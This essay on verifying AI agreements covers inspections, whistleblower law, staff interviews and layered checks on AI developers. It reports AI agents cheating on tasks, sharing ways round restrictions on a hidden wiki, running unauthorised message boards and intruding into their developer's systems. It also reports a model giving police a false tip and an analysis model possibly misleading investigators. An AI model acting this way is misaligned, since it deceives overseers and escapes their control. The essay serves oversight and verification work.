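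The host would need to protect the model's weights, its training methods, customers' data and any military work. Managed access could protect much of this. Staff could turn off screens and cover unusual equipment while inspectors counted racks and chose at random which ones to open. To check the software, both sides could agree in advance on a program that reads the records on the host's own machines and reports only whether a job exceeded the permitted size. Both sides would have to trust that program, and nobody has yet shown that one could withstand tampering by a determined state.

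Outsiders can also protect secrets after seeing them. METR (2026), the independent evaluator, sorts what developers show it into six confidentiality levels, and the strictest keeps information from most of its own staff. A company may accept this from an evaluator it knows, but a government would hardly accept it from a rival's inspectors and would want them not to see the secret at all. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. That is a good argument for inspecting companies, but a weaker one for inspecting a military data centre.

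Inspectors would also need the skill to recognise what they were looking at. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million.

False alarms could become the largest cost of an automatic trigger. Suppose it monitors 1,000 data centres, of which two are cheating, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones each month. That makes about 120 false alarms a year, so at most one inspection in sixty would be at a site that was cheating. A data centre with 100,000 chips, rented out at an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, would lose about $17 million if it stopped for 84 hours. If all 120 false alarms led to such a stoppage, the total loss would be about $2 billion a year. Most sites are much smaller and many inspections would not need to stop the work, but each visit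 would still put secrets at some risk.

A stricter trigger would raise fewer false alarms but miss more violations. It would be better to respond to an alarm by first asking the accused country to explain it. The draft treaty gives the country 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain it, compared with ten days to answer under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The country could usually use records to explain a broken sensor or a new customer in that time, and inspectors would travel only if the explanation was inadequate. Evidence could be lost during the delay, so the data centre should have to preserve its logs from the moment of the alarm.

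### METR at OpenAI

Nobody has yet carried out a challenge inspection of an AI developer. The closest example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI invited the investigators. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

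OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators' remit also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were any good. Fortune (2026) reports that the full account of what happened before and after the attack is in OpenAI's own report.

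Within those limits, METR had generous access. It received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted, and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of which had small gaps. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. But it could not search OpenAI's systems itself or test the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had also denied its own researchers access to that model.

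OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the scope and terms of the work. METR stated on the first page that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admitted that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this had affected some of its drafting judgements, though it stood by its findings. An inspector with a right to return would feel less of this pressure.

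The invitation had advantages that a right of entry might not provide. The first visit was planned for two days, and for the first two visits METR had only about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited it back and supplied far more. A hostile host could have let 84 hours run out while inspectors determined what to ask for. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the outside assessment also informed the company's own analysis, so OpenAI had a use for an accurate assessment.

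METR checked how complete its data were by picking 100 messages at random from the agents' board and looking for the record of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its records covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. Inspectors could use the same test wherever a host supplies two sets of data that ought to match.

Any inspection on this scale will also need AI to analyse the records. In this case they were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which made up the other 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably, and could not rule out that it had misled the inspectors. Inspectors should bring a model from a different developer, which the host's security rules would have to allow.

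The table compares the investigation with the two kinds of inspection that rest on a right of entry.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Any member state | Any party, or the Council | OpenAI |
| Who can stop it | Three-quarters of the Council | Any Council member | OpenAI |
| Who sets the scope | The request and the treaty | The Council and the treaty | OpenAI, partly by agreement with METR |
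| Time before access | Up to 108 hours after arrival | 24 hours after approval | Whatever OpenAI chose |
| What the host can withhold | Unrelated secrets, if it shows compliance another way | The draft gives no right to withhold, but inspectors must protect sensitive information and pass on only what is relevant to the treaty | Anything |
| Who receives the findings | The Council and the states involved | The Council | OpenAI first, then the public after redaction |

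Events soon after METR published showed how much the choice of scope mattered. In late August two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits on a German website for programmers. The Next Web reports that they traced the edits to OpenAI agents, which had been using the site to share ways of cheating on tasks and getting around restrictions. The activity dated from May. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had known for weeks and confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story.

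METR mentioned in its report that OpenAI's agents had been improvising message boards since May, but it had agreed not to investigate this. With a right of entry, METR could have asked OpenAI for every similar incident. It would still have needed a reason to ask, and in this case the reason came from two people who were searching the open web and had no access to OpenAI.

The White House accord's commitments do not mention such a right, but a company could grant one in its auditor's contract. The auditor would state its grounds in writing and get access within 24 hours. The company could shield unrelated secrets but could not choose the dates or the questions. If the company refused access, the auditor would report the refusal to the board's oversight committee and to the White House task force. The auditor should use the right at least once a year, even for a minor concern, so that the company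 has handled a request before it receives a serious one.

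## Whistleblowers, interviews and the tracking of personnel

Two outsiders discovered OpenAI's agents on the German website because the agents had posted on the open web. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, only people at OpenAI could have noticed. A challenge inspection needs an initial suspicion, whereas employees come across misconduct in their ordinary work, including kinds no inspector has thought of. Employees also often know the reason for it. For example, a log might show that a team switched off a safeguard in May, and someone on the team could explain that a manager had ordered it to meet a deadline.

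In the two-area model, insiders willing to talk raise the chance of detection in area 2 even if reviewers don't know where area 2 is. If that chance rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while the chance in area 1 stays at 0.6, total violations fall from 5.67 to 4.67.

Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors credited by the developers of well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Gemini. The better hidden a violation is, the more kinds of people it may involve. A false declaration about a training run might be known only to some engineers and executives, but a secret data centre also needs builders, guards, chip suppliers and accountants.

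### From first contact to a confirmed report

Baker and colleagues describe a whistleblower programme that could work even in a country whose government wants to stop its people from talking. The employer would have to send relevant staff at regular intervals to an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last equally long, so nobody could tell from its length who had reported something. Encrypted messages are not enough in such a country, because the employer may have tampered with the employee's computer or put a camera behind the desk.

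At the office, employees would read what their employer had declared about their own work. Representatives of both sides would watch over the computer from where they could not see the screen. An engineer who had not known anything was wrong might notice that the declaration left out a training run. A digital fingerprint would let the inspectors check that the engineer had read the same declaration they had received. The engineer could describe the violation and suggest where to look, but could not hand over model weights or code.

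Inspectors then have to confirm the claim with other evidence, such as computing logs, a second witness or a visit to the site. The United States based part of its case for invading Iraq in 2003 on an unconfirmed account from an Iraqi defector in Germany, whom intelligence officers called Curveball. He described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and later admitted that he had made them up. He had been seeking asylum, which is one of the incentives Baker and colleagues suggest offering to whistleblowers. They would reward only allegations that inspectors can confirm independently.

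Money is the other obvious incentive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, give the example of three people who reported that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' funds. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the three received $83 million. Breaking a voluntary AI pledge usually carries no fine, so rewards would need another source, such as a fund that the companies pay into in advance.

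The last step is to protect the person, which may mean keeping their name secret, saving their job or getting their family out of the country. This protection failed badly in two famous arms-control cases.

### Vanunu and Mirzayanov

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985. American experts had visited the site in the 1960s and found no sign of weapons work. According to later accounts, the Israelis had walled off the lifts to the underground floors before the visits. Vanunu worked on those floors, where Israel separated plutonium, and secretly took about 60 photographs.

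He took them to *The Sunday Times* in London, which spent weeks checking his story. A British nuclear physicist questioned him for two days, and a former designer of American bombs studied the evidence. By the time the newspaper published the story in October 1986, Israeli agents had lured Vanunu to Rome, drugged him and taken him to Israel by ship. A court convicted him of treason and espionage. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement, and after his release in 2004 the government barred him from leaving the country.

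His evidence that the plant existed was strong. The newspaper's estimate that Israel had up to 200 warheads was weaker because it depended on how much plutonium the plant had made over many years. Many later estimates are less than half as high. An insider who describes one building accurately may still be a poor source on the whole programme.

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet nerve agents, where he made sure that foreign spies could not detect traces of the work. In September 1992, the month negotiators finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, he and another chemist described a new family of nerve agents, the Novichok agents, in the newspaper *Moscow News*. The institute had kept working on them while the government negotiated the ban. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov, jailed him and tried him behind closed doors, but dropped the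 case in 1994 after protests at home and abroad. He then moved to the United States.

Both men went to newspapers, and no inspectorate had the authority to follow up what they revealed. Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the OPCW did not open until 1997. Even then, the Novichok agents were not added to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists until 2020, almost 28 years after Mirzayanov described them.

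### Reprisals after complaints to the UN

People who report ordinary abuses also face reprisals, as Vanunu and Mirzayanov did for revealing military secrets. Anyone can complain about a human rights violation to the UN's Special Procedures, independent experts who work for the Human Rights Council. The experts may then write to the government, naming the victims and often the organisation that spoke up for them, and they later publish the letter.

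Researchers who examined letters sent by experts between 2010 and 2021 found that governments tended to retaliate. In their preferred estimate, each additional letter increased repression of civil society groups by 6.5 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. Recorded reprisals against people who had cooperated with UN human rights bodies rose by 24 per cent of a standard deviation. The pattern appeared in democracies as well as dictatorships. In India, press reports of repression against particular organisations increased after the letters named them.

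A government that is becoming more repressive will attract more complaints anyway, so the researchers used turnover among the experts as an instrumental variable. Newly appointed experts handle fewer complaints. This is sensible, but turnover is the same for every country in a given year, so a worldwide trend could still distort the result. The researchers also surveyed 485 organisations in 15 countries, and 66 replied. Many said their relations with the government had worsened after they complained, and very few said relations had improved. Organisations that the government had already closed could not reply, so the survey may have missed some of the worst reprisals.

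Other research finds that complaints to a different UN body are associated with better treatment of the population as a whole. Both findings could be right, since a government might torture fewer prisoners and still punish the people who complained.

Because the letters named the complainants, governments knew exactly whom to punish. Leaving out the names would make complainants safer but the accusation vaguer and easier to dismiss. An AI auditor has the same problem on a smaller scale, since quoting an internal message from a team of six almost identifies the source.

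### Who SB 53 protects

In 2024 an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and the dangers the employees feared were not yet illegal.

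California's SB 53 partly fixed this. Any employee in the state already had protection when reporting a violation of the law to the government or to a manager who could correct it. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework or mislead the public about catastrophic risk, so employees who report either are now protected too. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that they could not previously have challenged a company's statements about its safety framework in this way.

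If a reported danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this definition could cover anyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, and a court may have to decide. Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models. An earlier version of the bill did cover them, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The analysis also lists a change that kept companies' risk assessments of internal models out of public view, which leaves insiders among the few people who could contradict those assessments. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises these late changes for narrowing who is eligible for protection.

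The danger must also come from what the law calls a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* shows that the definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would fall just below the law's threshold, whereas New York protects employees who warn of serious harm to even one person.

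Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires them to send monthly updates to the person who made the report and to share reports with the company's directors every quarter, leaving out any director accused in the report. But nothing explicitly forbids a company from trying to work out who sent an anonymous report, and the statute does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press.

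The rules on proof favour the employee. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can also give temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal is frightening other staff. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, or 0.002 per cent of the revenue at which SB 53 starts to treat a developer as large, so a lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat.

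OpenAI staff raised security concerns before the Hugging Face break-in. If one of them had taken those concerns to the attorney general, SB 53 might not have protected that employee. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was breaking the law or that a catastrophe was a real possibility, and the break-in that followed was far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe.

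### Europe's reporting tool and the bills in Congress

The European Commission has an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* explains that anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use it anonymously, in any official EU language. This seems to include contractors. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission's AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It has three months, or six in exceptional cases, to report what it has done.

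Until 2 August 2026, the EU's rules against retaliation did not automatically apply to reports about the AI Act, so whistleblowers who used the tool before then had to rely mainly on confidentiality. The EU rules are broader than SB 53's in some ways, and can also protect a whistleblower's relatives. LawAI considers this important in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. But an engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract probably could not use a European court to get their job back.

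The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger laws, consider Grassley's bill the best of the current proposals and its threshold much broader than SB 53's. The Great American AI Act, a wider bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions.

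In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors too. Congress has to pass that bill every year, so an amendment to it has a better chance of becoming law than a separate bill. By mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate's had got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The amendment was not yet law.

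Insiders have influenced Congress without these protections. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that in September, senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill prompted largely by an Anthropic researcher's resignation. But someone who resigns in protest can no longer see what the company does next.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

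On 1 October 2026, two days after signing the White House accord, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). All three had been posting regularly about AI safety in the weeks before (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026).

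The researchers replied with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak had been a point of contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and said he had removed sensitive details from anything he shared. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had made available to her, and had reported it within minutes. In the letter, the researchers warned that the dismissals had made other staff afraid to speak freely.

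OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust. It said an investigation had found clear policy violations and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information the researchers had mishandled.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for doing so. All three help AI whistleblowers as part of their work, so they are not neutral, but the timing is awkward for OpenAI. A company can welcome outside evaluators and still have good reasons to control what its staff send them. Leaked details of an unreleased model could help a competitor or a hacker. Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what the researchers shared and what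 their instructions were.

Even justified dismissals can discourage others from talking. An employee who reads about the case learns that contact with an evaluator can end a career, but not which kind of contact to avoid. Sayidali and colleagues describe similar uncertainty about a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

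SB 53 would probably not settle the October dispute either. Its list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who told METR about a catastrophic risk would have no protection for doing so. The auditors that the companies must hire by 31 December will not be on the list either. The companies could fill this gap in the auditors' contracts by stating what staff may share and promising that nobody will lose their job for answering an auditor's questions in good faith. An employee who was unsure about a document could ask the auditor's lawyers before sending it.

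### Questioning Iraq's scientists

Inspectors can ask to interview anyone who might know something, without waiting for a whistleblower to come forward. UN inspectors relied heavily on interviews in Iraq in the 1990s. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors in 2002 and 2003, told the Security Council that the earlier interviews had produced much valuable information, but that the presence of Iraqi officials, known as minders, had clearly intimidated some of the scientists. The minders sometimes interrupted the answers.

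In November 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to question people in private, in Iraq or abroad, and to take their families abroad with them. By late January, Blix's team had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad, and all had refused to talk without an Iraqi official present. By 7 March, inspectors had asked 38 people, and 10 had accepted. Blix wanted to hold interviews abroad, but the inspectors had held none there when they left Iraq later that month, before the invasion.

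Blix suggested that scientists refused private interviews because they could not later prove to the government that they had said nothing disloyal. A minder or a tape recorder therefore also protected the scientist. Moving abroad would have protected the scientist's immediate family but not the cousins and colleagues left behind.

Disclosing secrets can be dangerous for insiders, as it was for Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. He had run much of Iraq's weapons programme and defected to Jordan in 1995. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and handed over more than half a million pages of documents. Kamel returned to Iraq the following year after promises of a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

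After the invasion of Iraq, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Scientists who had told Blix's inspectors that Iraq had none were mostly right, but their answers had carried little weight. If a frightened scientist would deny having weapons whether or not they existed, an inspector learns nothing from the denial. An innocent government therefore has a good reason to let its scientists speak to inspectors alone, because their honest denials are then more credible.

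### Interviews under an AI agreement

Baker and colleagues propose three ways to learn from the people involved in AI development.

| | Whistleblower programme | Interviews | National intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the insider does | Chooses to report a violation | Answers questions, and may reveal one by accident | May not know that anyone is watching |
| Does it need the host's cooperation? | Partly, for regular private meetings | Yes | No |
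| Main weakness | Loyal or frightened staff keep quiet | Staff can agree on a false story | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Interviews under their plan would avoid some of the problems in Iraq. Many employees would be interviewed routinely, so accepting an invitation would not single anyone out. Inspectors would ask only about agreed subjects, which would protect trade secrets. They could ask several engineers separately the same narrow question, such as which weeks a training run took place, and compare the answers with the computing records. If the answers conflicted, inspectors could interview more people, chosen at random.

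The host might send stand-ins instead of the people who did the work. Baker and colleagues would compare the names with published papers and social media, and test whether each person knew what their job required. They don't recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could easily abuse them.

One of their safeguards could undermine another. They suggest that a company could ask its staff after interviews whether the inspectors had pressed them for trade secrets. That would deter spying by inspectors, but managers could also use the conversation to ask what staff had told the inspectors. It would be safer for an independent person to receive complaints about inspectors, so that managers have no reason to question staff about their interviews.

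Companies pose fewer difficulties than states here. An AI developer cannot imprison its engineers, and many of them could find another job quickly. But engineers may hold company shares worth millions of dollars, and foreign staff may need their employer to sponsor a visa. An auditor who wants frank answers should ask for both the shares and the visa sponsorship to be protected.

### Records of where specialists work

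Inspectors need a list of names before they can interview anyone, and the list may itself be evidence. Iraq first gave Blix's team about 400 names of people who had worked on its chemical, biological and missile programmes. Earlier inspectors had interviewed, or knew from documents, more than 3,500 people connected with those programmes. The gap gave inspectors a reason to ask where the unlisted people were, though it did not prove that they were still making weapons.

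An undeclared project needs specialists, just as it needs inputs like plutonium or chips, and their movements can reveal it. Payrolls, visas, job advertisements and lists of conference speakers might show that a dozen experts in the same narrow field had moved to one town or stopped publishing in the same year. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission and that the leading researchers were no longer publishing. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

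Flyorov's method would work less well for AI. Leading developers already keep many of their methods secret, so a researcher who stops publishing may have taken an ordinary job at one of them. Suppose monitors follow 10,000 AI specialists. Each year, 5 per cent of them stop publishing for innocent reasons, and another 20 stop because they join a secret project. Only 20 of the 520 who stopped publishing would be in the project. Monitors would do better to look for groups of researchers who stopped publishing together.

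Tracking personnel is more practical in small fields. A state that wanted to defeat monitoring devices built into AI chips would need specialists in hardware security. An academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, and said that the few groups best at breaking chips know each other. If several members of those groups took unexplained jobs, their colleagues would probably notice even without an official register.

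Governments can also keep in touch with specialists by paying them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which funded civilian research by former weapons scientists. The funding gave the scientists a reason to stay in contact, and the funders learned what they were working on. Participation was voluntary, so the funders could not learn through the center what happened to scientists who never applied. Russia later withdrew.

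A compulsory register would be far more intrusive. It would record where thousands of people live, travel and work, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and would be very useful to foreign spies or an abusive government. Suspicion might also fall mainly on people of certain nationalities. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022 to counter economic espionage, investigated many academics with links to China. Several prosecutions collapsed, and scientists of Chinese descent complained that the initiative had made them afraid to do ordinary research. Tracking can also lead to controls on movement. In 2025 the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek reportedly held some of its employees' passports to keep them from travelling.

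For most AI pledges, reviewers could count the staff on each large project instead of tracking individuals. A company would give its auditor these counts, and the auditor would compare them with each project's share of the computing. The company would need to explain why thousands of chips were assigned to a project with no named staff. The explanation might well be that AI agents were doing the work.

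### Fewer human witnesses

Insiders are useful mainly because there are so many of them. The formula for random samples of records also applies to them. If *n* people know about a violation and each has a chance *r* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The table uses invented reporting rates, and its largest group is the size of GPT-4's contributor list.

| People who know | Each has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting | 1 per cent | 5 per cent |
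|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 287 | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

Fear of reprisals greatly affects whether anyone in a large group reports misconduct. If dismissals elsewhere in the company cut each person's chance of reporting from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one of the 287 people reports falls from 94 to 25 per cent. In a team of five, a report is unlikely even at the higher rate.

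Both Wasil and colleagues and Baker and colleagues recognise that a violator could keep the group small and choose its members for loyalty. The formula would then be too optimistic, since it assumes that people decide independently, and people chosen for loyalty are likely to stay silent together. Keeping the group small used to limit what it could do, because five people could not build a frontier model. AI agents are weakening that limit. They already write much of the leading developers' code and do a growing share of the research, so a handful of people with enough computing power may soon be able to do what once took hundreds.

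Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as executives, supervisors and the staff who build and maintain data centres. Not all of them would make good witnesses. An electrician could reveal that a secret data centre exists, but could not tell whether the chips in a declared one were running a forbidden experiment. Misconduct by companies is more likely to happen inside known data centres, where the remaining witnesses would mostly be the people in charge.

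AI agents might replace some of the lost witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI agents that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove that training, but whoever removed it could become a whistleblower. False reports are a more immediate problem. An Anthropic model has already given Philadelphia police a false murder tip, and a model that runs in thousands of copies could send more reports than any inspectorate could read. A model's report should therefore prompt someone to check the logs, but not count as evidence by itself.

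A pledge could also keep human witnesses in place. For its riskiest internal projects, a developer could promise to give at least 20 people from different departments full access to the agents' work, and to replace some of them every few months. This would slow research down and spread secrets more widely, so companies would resist doing it for every project. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, even 20 people would reveal it less than a fifth of the time, so the pledge would do little unless they had good reason to believe reporting was safe.

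## Combining the mechanisms for companies and for states

Witnesses often stay silent, and the other mechanisms also miss a lot, so reviewers will want to use several at once. Suppose each of three checks catches a violation 40 per cent of the time. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, so together they catch about 78 per cent of violations. If they always fail together, they catch only 40 per cent, the same as one check.

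Most real combinations fall somewhere between. Let *s* be the share of violations that all three checks miss for a common reason, such as a model missing from the company's inventory. If each check still catches 40 per cent of all violations, and the checks fail independently on the rest, their joint chance of detection is

(1 − *s*) × (1 − (1 − 0.4 / (1 − *s*))³)

| Violations that all three checks miss for a common reason | Joint chance of detection |
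|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| 20 per cent | 70% |
| 40 per cent | 58% |
| 60 per cent | 40% |

Suppose *s* is 40 per cent. Two more checks that rely on the same inventory raise detection only from 58 to 60 per cent. A single extra check that doesn't rely on it, and is no better than the others, raises detection to 75 per cent.

The table also assumes that the violator doesn't know about the common gap. A company that knew every check started from its inventory could use unlisted models for its worst misconduct, and the three checks would then catch almost nothing.

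### Which checks share a weakness

Baker and colleagues treat their six verification methods, three technical and three human, as "largely independent" layers. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. The layers' independence is more convincing between technical and human methods than within either group, as the table suggests.

| Common weakness | Mechanisms that it affects |
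|---|---|
| The reviewed party leaves something off its inventory | Routine checks of listed models, random samples of logs |
| Staff are loyal or afraid | Whistleblower channels, interviews |
| Nobody suspects anything | Challenge inspections |
| Someone has tampered with the trusted computers that analyse the data | Network taps, power and heat sensors |
| The AI model that reads the records overlooks something | Any review with too many records for people to read |

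Challenge inspections add less to detection than they seem to, because a tip or some other evidence has to prompt them. They can prove misconduct that is already suspected, but they don't uncover other cases.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest parties, at least one check will flag 14 per cent of them. Requiring two checks to agree cuts that to under 1 per cent, but it cuts detection to 35 per cent, which is worse than one check alone. A sensible compromise is to send a written question after one alarm, and to have inspectors enter a building only after a second alarm or a bad answer.

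### How much a check may reveal

A check strong enough to settle whether a party is complying may also expose its secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Each side needs to see enough of the other's weapons to confirm compliance, but what it sees may also help it attack. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, no agreement is possible, even when both would prefer one to an arms race.

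One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors looking for weapons also learned about the units that guarded Saddam Hussein, and in 1999 journalists revealed that American intelligence had used the UN mission to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services. Iraq's complaint about spying was partly true, although it also had plenty to hide from honest inspectors.

For AI, the usual proposal is to have a machine check the secret material and give inspectors only the result. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes installing simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have examined. The separate centre would run agreed checks on sensitive material without revealing it.

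That would reduce how much a state has to show, but nobody can do it reliably yet. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computing in data centres cannot be verified today, but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. The compute needed for a given AI ability would fall by a factor of 243 in those five years, on the estimate Scher and colleagues use. Harack and colleagues allow for such rapid progress and for training runs split between many sites, but the devices would then have to go into small data centres as well as large ones.

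Short answers can also leak secrets if inspectors ask enough questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among a million, such as the approximate size of a secret training run. An agreement would therefore need to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask them. Baker and colleagues also urge caution about devices that can enforce rules as well as check them. A state is unlikely to install a device that lets a rival switch off its chips during a crisis, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

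AI in weapons is the hardest case. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying rules on it as very limited now and still limited after five years of work. An agreement would probably leave weapons out, which would make military programmes an obvious place to move forbidden work.

The conflict is milder for companies, because their own government can settle it. A government can order a company on its territory to open its records, punish it for refusing, and punish an auditor who leaks them. But a government that depends on a company's models for its defence may be reluctant to inspect that company closely. No one can compel a state in the same way. It must consent to inspection and can later withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, allows a member to leave on three months' notice.

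### One review cycle at a company

The White House accord does not use that power to compel, so the audits will depend on the six companies' contracts with their auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the omission matters because an auditor that helped design a company's safeguards, for example, would be assessing its own work.

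Stan reports that the companies must also announce a roadmap for their technical safety controls by 31 December. The roadmap would give an auditor something to test. A contract could then set out a first year like this one.

| 2027 | What happens | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| January | The auditor takes a list of models from the system that schedules computing, and receives digital fingerprints of the logs | An inventory that the company wrote for the audit |
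| February | The auditor compares the list with the total computing in the company's data centres and on its cloud bills | Unlisted models |
| March | The auditor examines the riskiest models, plus records and staff chosen by lottery | Work moved to wherever the company expects nobody to look |
| April | The auditor follows up tips and discrepancies, with access within 24 hours | Problems that the sample missed |
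| May | The company checks the draft for errors and secrets | Unfair findings and leaks |
| June | The board committee and the White House task force receive the full report, and the auditor publishes a shorter one | Findings that stay inside the company |
| December | The auditor retests what was wrong and takes a new inventory | Unfinished repairs and displacement |

The cloud bills in February are useful because they come from another company, so they are less likely to fail when the inventory does. OpenAI rents computing from Microsoft, and Anthropic rents it from Amazon. Neither cloud company signed the accord, so the developers would have to authorise them to release the bills. Each cloud company has also invested in the developer it supplies, so its evidence is not fully independent.

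Suppose the listed models account for 92 per cent of the computing. The company shows that hardware tests used another 5 per cent. The auditor asks about the remaining 3 per cent and finds a team running an unlisted model. In April a member of that team says that the model had internet access for six weeks, and the logs confirm it.

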